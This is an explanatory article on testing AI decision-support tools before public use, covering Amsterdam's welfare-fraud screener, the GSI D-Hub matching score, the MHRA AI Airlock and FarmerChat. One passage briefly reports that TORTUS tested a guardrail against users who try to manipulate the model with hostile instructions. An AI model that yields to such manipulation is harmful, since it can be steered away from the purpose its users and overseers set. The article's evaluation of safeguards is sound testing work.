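# Testing AI Decision-Support Tools with Stakeholder Panels and Synthetic Data Before Public Deployment

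## What is staged validation, and why test without real data?

A decision-support tool is software that ranks, scores, summarises or recommends while a person makes the decision. A public body or development organisation has to find out whether such a tool works before its staff use it, often without the records the tool will later read. In staged validation, testers put the tool through a planned sequence of tests, each closer to real use than the last, and a bad result at any stage can stop the tool or send it back for changes. In the early stages, invented data stand in for the records, and a group of future users, experts or affected people judges the tool.

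Amsterdam built a tool of this kind, called Smart Check, to screen welfare applications. It used 15 data points, including income, assets and housing, to label each application as worth investigating or not. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and a third decided on the benefit. In a hospital, a large language model (LLM), an AI model that produces text, might answer a doctor's question about whether two drugs are safe together, but the doctor still writes the prescription. In development aid, *AI-Powered Multi-Stakeholder Ecosystems for Global Development* (2026) presents the GSI D-Hub, a prototype platform that scores how well proposed solutions fit the needs of aid projects and ranks them for the organisations that run and finance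 the work.

Because a person uses the software's output to make the decision, a wrong output can still lead to a sound decision, and a correct output can lead to a poor one. Much of the difficulty of testing these tools comes from this.

### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its specification. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of the people they are for. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, phrase the two checks as "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) traces this wording to the software engineer Boehm in 1984.

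Smart Check shows the difference between verification and validation. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, states that the tool sent applications with a risk score above 0.56 for further investigation. A programmer can verify that rule by entering scores above and below 0.56 and checking which applications are sent on. Validation tests whether the applications above the threshold deserve investigation more than those below it, which can't be determined by comparing the code with the specification.

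Validation also holds for a particular setting. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes outside bodies to evaluate AI. They would tie each evaluation to a defined service or decision process, and the findings should not carry over automatically to another workflow, jurisdiction or group of users. Similarly, Melissa McCradden, who works on AI in children's medicine, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another.

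Developers' reports can mislead readers because "validation" and "testing" have more than one meaning. People in machine learning sometimes use "validation" for the tuning phase, in which they compare versions of a model and pick the settings. Reich, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device (AIaMDs)*, use it for the more demanding task of confirming, with objective evidence, that a device meets the requirements of its intended use. A developer who reports good validation results may mean only that the model did well on the data used to tune it. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a framework for the UK public sector, uses "testing" for the whole system, including interfaces and data flows, and "evaluation" for the model alone. This distinction is useful because even a good model can be part of a system that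 loses some of the information submitted to it.

### What the stages consist of

Synthetic data are artificial records, texts or cases that testers create to resemble real ones. A tester might write imaginary benefit applications by hand, draw them from a statistical model or ask an LLM to compose them. Reich and colleagues judge such data partly by fidelity, which is how closely they reproduce the statistical properties and relationships of real data, and partly by representativeness, which is how well they cover the people the tool will meet. A set of synthetic patients may reproduce the link between age and blood pressure very well but include nobody over eighty. Realism is how true to life the data look to people who know the field. Testers who have no real records can ask an expert to judge realism, but they cannot measure fidelity, because that requires real data for comparison. For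 *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (2025), Kapania, Ballard and colleagues interviewed 29 AI practitioners and responsible-AI experts in the United States. The practitioners reported that most checking of synthetic data amounted to "spot-checking" or "eyeballing".

A stakeholder panel is a selected group of users, experts, funders or affected people who examine a tool and give structured feedback, such as ratings on a fixed scale or answers to set questions. The choice of members matters because people notice what their work or life has taught them to notice. The D-Hub's developers drew all twelve evaluators from the network of organisations the platform was to serve. For *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) worked with a broader group of 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy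 groups. The group was made up of agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers, and advocates for people who had been through difficult dealings with public services. They considered how an agency should decide whether to build a proposed tool at all, an earlier question than most panels take up.

In a silent run, the tool works on real incoming cases but its output affects no decision. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes how Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this with a model that predicts how long a child with a heart condition will stay. The model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions in the first half of 2024. The team stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them and later compared them with the actual stays. Hiding the predictions protects patients from bad ones. It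 also keeps the test accurate, because clinicians who see a predicted discharge date may plan around it and make it come true. Medical researchers mostly call this a silent trial, and they have no agreed way of running one. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 of them, published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs on the spot against what was true of the patients. The studies also reported relatively little about how people would work with the tools.

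In a live pilot, an agency uses the tool on a limited scale, and the output affects real decisions. Amsterdam first ran Smart Check on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In the pilot in the summer of 2023, the city ran it on all incoming applications, and a flag could lead to an investigation.

How these pieces fit together depends on the field. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six steps for a tool that would advise on heart-rhythm drugs:

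1. development and testing on past records
2. tests on data from other places and later periods
3. a silent run
4. a small study of how clinicians use the tool
5. a randomised trial against ordinary prescribing
6. monitoring after release

Evidence gates separate the steps. A stage gate is a set of criteria, fixed in advance, that a tool must meet before it enters the next stage. The heart-drug pathway begins with real patient records. Testers who have none must use synthetic data and a panel in the first stages instead.

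### Why real data may be out of reach

Data-protection law is one reason to test without real data, and it can apply even when the test doesn't involve AI. The Norwegian Confederation of Sport was testing a move of its database to the cloud when an error exposed personal data about 3.2 million people online for 87 days, including 486,447 children aged 3 to 17. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority fined the confederation €125,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the authority also found that the confederation had no legal basis for testing with these data, because synthetic data, or at least far fewer records, would have been enough.

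The law allows some tests on real records. Amsterdam, for example, ran Smart Check on its own applicants' files. But it could not legally share those files with the journalists at Lighthouse Reports, so they designed tests for the city to run and received only totals. Outside developers and panel members will often face the same restriction.

Organisations also withhold information from one another for commercial or political reasons. A platform that matches aid projects with funders needs budgets, track records and some idea of what each funder will back. Organisations that compete for the same money have little reason to share this information for a prototype. The D-Hub's developers used invented organisations, so evaluators could try the whole process without exposing anyone's confidential information.

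Sometimes there are no real data to withhold. A new benefit has no past claimants, and a new matching platform has no history of matches that worked or failed. Even a long-running service may lack the records that a test needs. Amsterdam built Smart Check's training data from past investigations, so the data cover only applications that someone chose to investigate and don't show what investigating the others would have found.

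In poorer countries, even a long-running service may have few records, or only paper ones. *AI-Powered Multi-Stakeholder Ecosystems for Global Development* identifies sparse data and widely varying local conditions as common problems in development work. Records borrowed from a richer country may not fit the local setting. Synthetic data may not fill the gap either, and are probably least able to do so where real data are scarcest. A generator trained on little local data has little to imitate, and practitioners interviewed by Kapania and colleagues had trouble generating data that accurately depicted members of underrepresented groups.

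The remaining reason is that experimenting on people can harm them. Kawakami and colleagues recount that Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system, MiDAS, for more than two years before realising that over 90 percent of the cases it flagged were false. By then the system had affected hundreds of thousands of people. A flag can do damage even when it leads to no penalty. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand applicants' bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, and Lighthouse Reports describes such investigations as stressful and sometimes traumatising. A silent run avoids this harm because nobody acts on the output. However, it still needs lawful access to live cases from an existing service, so it cannot simply replace the synthetic stage.

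### Three properties and a fourth question

With synthetic data and a panel, testers can examine three properties: stability, usability and realism.

Stability means that the tool keeps running and gives consistent outputs when someone repeats a case, rewords it or changes it slightly. A tool can meet one of these demands without the other. For example, a website that never crashes may still rank the same project third on Monday and ninth on Tuesday. Consistency also differs from correctness. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, sort 1,200 questions to the UK Prime Minister into 21 policy topics under eight reasonable setups. The setups were almost equally accurate, matching human coders' labels on between 68.2 and 70.3 percent of questions, yet 24.3 percent of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. On 191 questions, all eight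 setups chose the same label but the human coders chose a different one. The coders may have been wrong on some of those, but all eight setups ran on the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight independent judges would be.

Usability means that the intended users can complete their tasks with the tool and understand its output. For a doctor using an LLM, that includes noticing when an answer is made up. Yorke points to UK guidance that recommends testing whether non-technical users can identify made-up, biased or off-topic outputs. A tool can be pleasant to use and still fail this test badly, because fluent text gives readers few signs that something is wrong.

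The D-Hub's panel rated the realism of the synthetic data separately from the platform's responsiveness and clarity. Realism is a property of the test data rather than the tool, but it limits how far the stability and usability results can be trusted. If every synthetic benefit application is complete and unambiguous, the tool will run smoothly and caseworkers will find it easy to use. Amsterdam's real applications, however, were sometimes incomplete or ambiguous, and those were the ones that might need further research.

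The three properties leave open a fourth question, whether decisions improve. *AI as an intervention* argues that developers of medical AI should start with that question and evaluate a tool as they would a treatment, by asking whether patients do better with it. On that view, a silent run can show how a model behaves under natural conditions but not the effect of its advice, because nobody receives the advice. To measure that effect, developers need a trial in which people receive it, and randomised trials are expensive.

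A tool can also pass every earlier test and still address the wrong problem. Kawakami and colleagues trace many failures in public services to the first decisions about what a tool is for. Some clinical tools, for example, were built for problems that clinicians did not have. Amsterdam at least had a clear aim, which was to investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. But Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased in the live pilot, and the chance of an investigation finding a problem was barely different from when caseworkers worked on their own. For a tool that answers doctors' questions, the equivalent measure would be how patients fare, and for a matching platform it would be whether the funded projects do any good, which may take years to find out.

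## How did one development platform pass through four test cycles?

The developers of the GSI D-Hub ran four rounds of tests in three months without using any real records. Their paper, *AI-Powered Multi-Stakeholder Ecosystems for Global Development*, came out in March 2026 and has enough detail for readers to compare the developers' conclusions with what they did.

In *The Government Has the Problem. A GovTech Has a Solution*, Bolaji and Adepoju (2026) describe the kind of problem such a platform is meant to solve. A health ministry official in Nairobi has spent three years trying to start a digital patient records system. The official has political support and at least some of the money, but no credible link to the companies that have already solved the problem elsewhere in Africa.

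Researchers at the University of Arkansas at Little Rock built the D-Hub with the Global Solutions Initiative (GSI) to provide such links. Its users are deployers (organisations with a need to meet), solution providers and financiers. A deployer describes its need using prompts and question templates. The platform then ranks the available solutions and shows how well each fits on six dimensions. The deployer can filter the list, compare solutions side by side and change how much each dimension counts. Once two parties match, they move to a "deal room", where they exchange documents and set milestones.

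### The invented organisations and the four cycles

To test the platform, the developers invented more than 250 organisations in 45 countries. Deployers made up 35 percent of them, providers 38 percent and financiers 27 percent. The needs were in agriculture (30 percent), water (20), energy (20), health (15) and education (15). Each record had fields such as location, scale, budget and verification status. The developers don't explain how they generated the records or which real figures they imitated.

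The dataset is also small, with about six organisations per country, of which only about two would be providers. If the providers were spread evenly, a deployer looking for a local water company would often have found none. Ranking is hardest when many similar candidates compete for the same job, and this dataset probably tested that very little.

The twelve evaluators from GSI's network represented all three groups of users. In the first cycle, which covered the concept, they confirmed which organisations the platform was for and what role each group would play, and that they wanted to see how the matching worked. In the second, they tried a prototype of the interface, and the developers made the navigation more consistent and settled on "needs" and "solutions" as standard terms. The third covered the full system running on the synthetic data. The developers report that the system was stable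 and responsive, and that they validated the scoring model. The fourth was a strategic review, which produced a plan to scale up and add other data.

Elsewhere in the paper, the developers list the four cycles as architecture verification, prototype usability, system performance and interpretability refinement. The middle two match the account above but the last doesn't, so it is unclear whether the evaluators spent the final cycle testing improved explanations or planning the launch. The developers report an outcome for each cycle, but they describe no stage gates and don't say what result would have counted as a failure.

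### How the score works

The matching is simpler than the words "AI-assisted" might suggest. It is a weighted sum, and nothing in it learns from data. For a need *i* and a solution *j*, the score is:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{6} w_k f_k(i,j)$$

Here *f_k* is the fit on dimension *k*, from 0 (no fit) to 1 (perfect fit), and *w_k* is the weight of that dimension. The weights add up to 1, and the platform shows the result on a scale from 0 to 100.

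The table below applies the D-Hub's weights to two made-up solutions, A and B. Each solution's points are its fit multiplied by the weight.

| Dimension | Weight (%) | A's fit | A's points | B's fit | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geographic fit | 20 | 0.9 | 18.0 | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Temporal fit (timing) | 15 | 0.8 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 10.5 |
| Budget fit | 20 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 0.9 | 18.0 |
| Capability fit | 25 | 0.9 | 22.5 | 0.7 | 17.5 |
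| Provider credibility | 15 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 12.0 |
| Population alignment | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **72.0** | | **72.5** |

B is ahead by half a point. Now suppose a user moves 5 points of weight from budget to capability. A gains 4.5 points on capability and loses 2 on budget, for a total of 74.5. B gains 3.5 and loses 4.5, for a total of 71.5. A now leads by three points.

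Each point of weight that moves from budget to capability raises A by 0.5 and lowers B by 0.2, so the two draw level after about 0.7 of a point, much less than 5. Sensible people could easily disagree by more than 0.7 of a point about how much a budget matters.

I would be wrong to call this a bug in the formula.

A fits the need well but the budget badly, while B does the opposite, and any single score has to trade need against budget. A user who sees B at 72.5 and A at 72.0 could be misled into thinking B is the better solution. Adjustable weights add another risk, because a user who already prefers A can look for weights that put it first.

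The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) has analysts check for such reversals as the last main step of a weighted comparison, by changing the scores or weights to see whether the top option stays on top. In the guide's example, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5. When the weight of one criterion rises from 50 to 60 percent and two others each drop by 5 percentage points, C leads by 83 to 82.5.

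The D-Hub's developers report no such check, though they could have run one on the synthetic data alone by varying each weight by 5 points and counting how often the top-ranked solution changed. The count might not hold for real organisations, but it would have given evaluators a reason not to read much into small gaps in score.

The guide also warns against setting weights by importance alone. Safety matters a lot to a family buying a car, but if all the cars on the list are about equally safe, it should count for little in choosing between them. Analysts should therefore consider how far the best and worst options differ on each criterion, and how much that difference matters. The D-Hub's developers write that they derived the weights from stakeholder feedback, but don't describe how. Even if stakeholders did consider the differences between providers, the weights may not suit real providers,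 because those in the dataset were invented and real ones may differ more in capability or less in price.

*The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, recommends against simple weighting and scoring because it "lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency". Yet the D-Hub's evaluators gave the transparency of its algorithm 4.8 out of 5. These views are compatible. Evaluators could see and change every weight, but that doesn't explain why capability is weighted at 25 percent rather than 20. The paper also doesn't define the fit scores, so a reader can't work out what a solution costing twice the budget would score.

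Because the formula adds up the points for each dimension, strength on one can also make up for failure on another. A solution that is entirely wrong for the people it is meant to serve loses only 5 points out of 100. One that fails completely on budget loses 20 and could still score 80. A user might filter out such solutions, but the score alone doesn't rule them out.

### The ratings and the gains

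The evaluators rated six aspects of the platform on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Aspect | Rating |
|---|---|
| Dashboard usefulness | 4.9 |
| Algorithm transparency | 4.8 |
| Synthetic data realism | 4.7 |
| Scalability confidence | 4.7 |
| Interface clarity | 4.6 |
| System responsiveness | 4.5 |

The developers attribute the "slightly lower" rating for scalability to the stronger infrastructure and governance that a real launch would need. But clarity and responsiveness both scored lower than scalability.

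With only twelve evaluators, the ranking of the six aspects means little. If everyone answered every question and the ratings are averages, 4.9 means eleven fives and a four, while 4.5 could be six fives and six fours. The gap between the best and worst aspects would then be five people choosing a four instead of a five. The developers don't publish the individual answers or separate the financiers' ratings from the providers', so a problem that affected only one group could go unnoticed. All six ratings may also be too high if evaluators were kind to a project from their own network.

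The 4.7 for realism reflects evaluators' agreement that the regional spread and the sums of money were realistic enough to test the platform's workflows. But the developers couldn't measure fidelity without a real dataset. Participants in the study behind *ReLEAF* (2026), a framework for sharing data between custodians and researchers, said that validation on real data is necessary unless the synthetic data's fidelity is guaranteed.

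The developers also report gains between the early and late cycles:

| Dimension | Early cycles | Late cycles | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | Partial | Full coverage | +40% |
| Algorithm clarity | Moderate | High | +35% |
| Stakeholder confidence | Moderate | Strong | +33% |
| Usability | Developing | Mature | +28% |
| Response latency | Acceptable | Improved | +22% |

They base these figures on "qualitative triangulation and aggregated metrics" and give no starting scores, final scores or response times, so readers can't recalculate a 28 percent gain from "developing" to "mature".

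Even with the scores, the percentages could be hard to interpret, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. If the usability ratings rose from 3.6 to 4.6 on the scale from 1 to 5, the gain would be 28 percent. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 4, the ratings would rise from 2.6 to 3.6, a gain of 38 percent. The gain in data completeness has a different weakness, because the developers wrote the data themselves and could make them more complete by filling in fields that real organisations may leave blank.

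### Checking the conclusions against the design

The developers conclude that explainable recommendations improve trust and usability, but they report no comparison group. To support that conclusion, they would have needed one, such as a second group using the same platform with the explanations hidden, or a group matching projects by hand as organisations do now. If the same evaluators took part in every cycle, some of the improvement could also come from practice, since people usually find an interface easier the fourth time they use it.

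A bolder claim is that perceived fairness and transparency predicted user acceptance better than the algorithm's complexity did. The paper describes only one scoring model, so there is no sign that complexity varied. The evaluators may well have liked the simple score, but the study can't show that they would have liked a complex one less.

In the paper's abstract, the developers also credit the platform with greater "decision confidence". But confidence can rise while decisions get worse. The developers report no measurements of the decisions themselves, such as which solutions the evaluators chose, how long they took, or whether they would have chosen differently without the scores.

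The choice of evaluators made agreement even more likely. The developers gathered requirements through interviews and workshops with GSI members, derived the weights from stakeholder feedback, and then asked people from GSI's network to evaluate the result. Evaluators valued being able to check that the algorithm reflected their institutions' priorities, which it was likely to do given how it was developed. Their approval is decent evidence that the developers listened, but it doesn't show that choosing projects by those priorities leads to success, or that organisations outside the network share them.

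Some of these gaps were hard to avoid in a three-month study of a prototype, but the developers could have tested the ranking itself without any real data. *AllotNet* (2026), which presents a model of moral judgement in allocating humanitarian aid, validates that model on a synthetic population. The researchers build a known answer into the data and check whether the model recovers it. For the D-Hub, outside experts could have invented a water project and three providers that would suit it. The developers could then have hidden those three among the other providers and seen where the platform ranked them. Such a test would depend on the experts' idea of a suitable provider, but it could show that the platform ranked providers poorly. The D-Hub paper reports no test of this kind.

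### What the study does show

The study does show that evaluators could take an invented need through the workflow to a match, and that the system could handle a few hundred organisations. The second cycle also fixed the platform's terminology, which is probably the panel's clearest success. Ministries, companies and banks may use different words for the same thing, and it is much cheaper to discover this with twelve people and a prototype than after a launch.

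Anyone with the fit scores and weights can also check the score by redoing the sum by hand, as in the example above, and dispute a particular number. An organisation that thinks 5 percent is too little weight for population alignment can change it. This is possible because the formula is simple. The developers may later combine it with machine learning, and the evaluators' trust in the present version wouldn't automatically carry over.

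The paper recommends regional pilots to test governance and whether the platform can work with other systems. The developers leave real-world data and links to measurable development outcomes for future work. A pilot could therefore succeed on governance and compatibility without showing that the platform makes good matches.

Experience with an older platform, WIPO GREEN, suggests that a pilot should also count the partnerships users form. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, set up the platform in 2013 to connect owners of green technology with organisations that need it, through an online database and face-to-face events. In the agency's Internal Oversight Division's *Evaluation of Program 18* (2018), users called the database relevant to their work but rated its effectiveness relatively poorly. The evaluation found no evidence that the database alone had led to any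 partnership. Of the 31 event attendees who answered a question about partnerships, 10 had formed at least one as a result of an event.

Only 10 percent of the people invited to the WIPO GREEN survey replied, and the D-Hub's scores and deal rooms might work better than WIPO GREEN's database did. But a panel that was asked only whether the database was relevant would have missed the database's main weakness. Counting partnerships wouldn't show what came of them either, and WIPO GREEN had no system for tracking the results of those that began at its events.

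## In what order should the tests run, and what must a tool pass to move on?

The D-Hub's developers ran four cycles without saying in advance what would count as a pass. Two larger programmes have planned their test sequences in more detail. The UK medicines regulator's programme for medical AI stops before a tool affects any patient. The other, which development organisations wrote for tools such as tutoring apps and farming chatbots, brings in real users at the second of four levels.

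### The AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) opened the AI Airlock in 2024 to test real medical AI products with their makers and learn where existing rules fit such products badly. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), about 40 developers applied, five got places and four finished. MHRA staff and each company studied the product and the relevant rules, wrote a test plan, and then tested in up to three environments.

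"Simulation" is a workshop where regulators, clinicians, engineers and lawyers discuss set questions about the product. It needs no data, so a company can take part with little more than a concept. In virtual testing, the company runs its model on real or synthetic data and measures how accurate and reliable it is. Philips used virtual testing to examine synthetic radiology reports. In real-world testing, a hospital runs the product alongside its normal work, but nobody uses the output to make decisions about patients.

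In the pilot, that last environment was mostly a silent run. But in the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, "real-world testing" meant using retrospective or synthetic data, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). To interpret a claim that a product has passed real-world testing, readers therefore need to know which cases the testers used.

The environments also aren't successive stages. In the second phase, three developers began virtual and real-world tests in December 2025 or January 2026, and the workshops followed in February. Four other developers took part only in workshops. This arrangement works for a regulator that wants to learn about its own rules, but an agency deciding whether to adopt a tool needs a stricter order, because each later test exposes more people to the tool's mistakes.

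TORTUS, a second-phase product that listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes, shows why a virtual test can't replace a later one. Its developers added a guardrail against users who try to manipulate the model with hostile instructions. In virtual tests, the guardrail significantly reduced the amount of content outside the product's purpose. It had no significant effect when they ran it in the background of real use, because real users rarely tried to manipulate the model. A separate mechanism for removing made-up content worked in both settings.

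A silent run can also overturn a good result. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether an infant has a blocked kidney. The chance that it would rank a randomly chosen affected infant above an unaffected one was 0.90 in the original tests but 0.50 in the silent run, no better than a coin toss. The infants' ages and the side of the blockage had shifted, and the images came in a different format. A test on old records would probably not have revealed any of this.

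### The four-level playbook

The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) presents a common set of tests agreed on by 30 experts in computer science, economics, gender studies and development. The experts wanted to combine the approaches of technology teams, who often ignore a product's effects, and economists, who often ignore the technology. The table shows the playbook's four levels of testing alongside the Airlock's three environments.

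| Stage | What testers examine | People involved | Data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlock: simulation | Purpose, risks and rules | Regulators, clinicians, other experts | None needed | Expert opinion |
| Airlock: virtual | Accuracy and reliability | Developers, some expert reviewers | Real or synthetic records | Performance scores |
| Airlock: real-world | Performance and fit with the work | Clinicians and developers | Real records in the pilot; past or synthetic ones in phase 2 | Behaviour close to real conditions |
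| Playbook 1: model | Whether the AI system answers well | Engineers and subject experts | Example questions with ideal answers | Scores against set thresholds |
| Playbook 2: product | Whether people start and keep using it | Real users | Usage logs | Rates of first use and return |
| Playbook 3: user | Changes in knowledge, attitudes and behaviour | Real users | Logs, surveys, interviews | Early signs of an effect |
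| Playbook 4: impact | Health, income, learning | Users and a comparison group | Outcome measurements | An estimate of the effect |

The Airlock's evidence ends roughly where the playbook's second level begins, so an agency could run one after the other. None of the playbook's levels is a silent run. This is practical for a public chatbot, because the answer is the whole service and hiding it would leave the user without help. Developers could still run the chatbot on real questions while human advisers write the replies. A silent run is easier to arrange for a tool that advises staff, and it belongs between levels 1 and 2. McCradden would like silent runs to become mandatory in medicine, Adelaide University reports.

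The playbook also sets a minimum for each level. At level 1, a team needs at least 30 to 50 example questions, two or three quality standards, including one for safety, and a threshold for each before release. Fifty questions are enough to catch a tool that often fails, but too few to reliably detect rare errors. If a tool gives no dangerous answers to 50 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be almost 6 percent.

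### FarmerChat at each level

FarmerChat, built by the development organisation Digital Green, answers farmers' questions about crops, livestock and pests. It reaches around 1.6 million farmers in six countries, according to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote.

For level 1, Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, had experts in the Indian state of Bihar correct answers to farmers' questions. They then split each corrected answer into single facts, about nine on average, such as how much urea to apply per hectare and on which day. On 1,197 questions kept out of training, GPT-4o Mini supplied 26.2 percent of the experts' facts before it was trained on the experts' material and 50.3 percent afterward. But the share of its own facts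 that matched the experts' fell from 64.3 to 53.3 percent.

Singh and colleagues accept the trade because they judge that leaving out a dose or a safety instruction is riskier than adding something slightly off. That depends on what the model adds, since an unmatched fact might be true but missing from the experts' answer, or it might be a wrong dose. They checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for outright contradictions and found about six before training and about three after training and a rewriting step that adds safety advice. The drop is encouraging, but these numbers are far too small to settle the matter.

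The averages also hide poor results on some topics. On a combined measure of completeness and correctness, the trained model scored 61.1 percent for irrigation and 22.7 percent for when to harvest vegetables, although the second figure probably comes from only about a dozen questions. If the pass mark applied only to the average, a tool that gives poor harvest advice could still pass.

At level 2, Digital Green changed one thing at a time. Dropping a long registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent. When a phone company waived data charges, queries rose by 31 percent. Users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, which could mean interest or confusion. Usage tests like these find problems that level 1 can't. IFPRI's *Beyond the model* gives the example of hidden language options in farm advice tools, which no accuracy score picks up.

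For level 3, 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 users in Kenya by phone. Seven in ten said they had applied the app's advice in the past 30 days. Interviewers also asked about each farmer's latest question and what the farmer did next, and researchers later compared those actions with the advice in the app's logs. Neither the farmers nor the interviewers could see the logged advice during the call, so they couldn't steer the answers towards it. Only 49 percent of the actions matched the advice fully or partly. Some farmers may have adapted the advice sensibly, and others may have acted on something they heard elsewhere. The users were also unusually well educated (51 percent had attended a university or polytechnic), so people who read less well may fare differently.

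Level 4 testing is under way. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a randomised trial in 600 Kenyan villages, with 150 villages in each of four groups: the app, a motivational video, both or neither. The trial covers two farming seasons and ends in March 2027. The main outcomes are farmers' use of advice services, their knowledge and practices, and their ability to make decisions. Income and harvests are secondary. Under the playbook's definitions, many of the main outcomes belong to level 3, though the trial measures them with a proper comparison group.

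These results don't all come from testing the same product. The level 1 scores come from an experimental model answering questions from Bihar. Singh and colleagues describe a working FarmerChat that looks up answers in a library of farming documents. The survey and the trial are in Kenya. Each level is useful to Digital Green, but the Kenyan farmers in the survey may never have used the model that supplied 50.3 percent of the facts.

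### The dispute over order

Abrol, Chia and colleagues set out the four levels in *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* and warned funders against asking for impact studies too early, mostly because of the time and money involved. A team can change a prompt and retest the model quickly, whereas a trial that measures incomes or exam results takes months or years. If the model is unreliable or nobody uses the product, the trial will probably find no effect, and the team could have learned why for much less money.

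IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* offers a different sequence. The team runs an impact evaluation soon after the product settles, which gives a baseline. It then runs A/B tests, which randomly give some users the current version and others a new one, and keeps whichever version does better. When enough has changed, it runs another impact evaluation.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, and IDinsight itself calls its sequence only "slightly different". It also wants a working model, a working product and early changes in users' behaviour before the first impact study. The difference is that IDinsight uses that study as the reference point for later comparisons, so a team that keeps postponing it has nothing to compare later results with.

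Suppose a trial finds that version A raises a farmer's yearly income by $40, and an A/B test later finds that version B adds $10 more. IDinsight would estimate B's effect at roughly $50. This estimate assumes farmers without the app are no better informed than they were during the trial. If they have since started asking a free general chatbot, A may now raise income by only $15, and B by $25. The A/B test can't detect this change because everyone in it has the app. IDinsight acknowledges that the assumption is strong and becomes less reliable over time.

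In my view IDinsight has the better case for products that keep changing, provided somebody checks the $40 again every so often.

IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* proposes a bigger change than the organisation's first proposal. It argues that the four levels focus too much on the tool's user and overlook everyone else. A midwife may use a risk-prediction tool perfectly and refer more women to hospital, but the women gain nothing if there is no transport or the hospital is full. A process evaluation checks for such problems by comparing what happened when the programme ran with what the plan assumed. IDinsight would require a satisfactory result before an impact study starts. The playbook's final version includes process evaluations as a method for use at any level, but drops this requirement. I'd keep it for public services, where a caseworker or a nurse nearly always stands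 between the tool and the person it is supposed to help.

Practitioners often start with whatever worries them most instead of following either order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed organisations that work this way. Cliniva, a women's health provider, took a rough chatbot straight to users because it most needed to know whether they wanted one. Starting with the biggest risk is sensible when an early mistake does little harm. With a tool that can trigger a fraud investigation, the biggest risk is harm to applicants, so starting there still means testing the model before anyone uses it.

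### How to write a stage gate

Whatever the order of the tests, someone has to decide at each stage gate whether the tool moves on. The gate needs a metric, a threshold, a condition for subgroups, a named decision-maker and a rule for stopping, and the agency has to write all of them down before the test begins. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a tool and sees it score 48 percent can easily persuade itself that a threshold of 50 percent was too strict.

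The threshold should mark a difference that matters in practice. With enough cases, a statistical test will detect a change too small to matter, and with few cases it can miss a serious one. The gate also has to specify how long the tool must perform. MHRA describes Octopath, a cancer-detection tool that found about 91 percent of the cases it should have, but with results that varied noticeably from week to week. Such a tool could pass a short test in a good week. Subgroups need their own condition because acceptable overall performance can hide poor performance for some patients, as the Airlock's work on the skin-cancer tool DeepX AI highlighted.

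Here is an example gate for a city that wants to move a tool from a silent run to a live pilot. The tool flags benefit applications for investigation. I chose the numbers to illustrate the method, and a real city would have to debate them.

| Part of the gate | Rule |
|---|---|
| Test | The tool runs unchanged for three months on incoming applications, with its flags hidden from staff. Experienced caseworkers from outside the project re-examine 2,000 applications drawn at random. They don't know which ones the tool flagged or which ones their colleagues chose to investigate. |
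| Metric | The share of flagged applications that the reviewers think need investigating. |
| Threshold | The 95 percent confidence interval for this share must lie entirely above 50 percent. The share must also be higher than for the applications that staff chose themselves. |
| Subgroup condition | Among applications that the reviewers clear, the tool may not flag any group by sex, age, nationality or household type more than 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. Reviewers examine extra cases until each group has 400 cleared applications. The extra cases count only here. |
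| Decision-maker | The director of benefits, named in the document, signs the decision after reading written advice from a council of benefit recipients. Nobody who works on the tool may sign. |
| Stop rule | Missing any condition blocks the pilot. The team may try once more, with new applications and new reviewers. A second failure ends the project. If a flag reaches a caseworker during the run, the city halts the run and discards the results. |

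If the tool flags 400 of the 2,000 applications, the reviewers must agree with at least 220 of those flags, or 55 percent. Agreement on 201 would be just over half, but the true share could easily be 46 percent.

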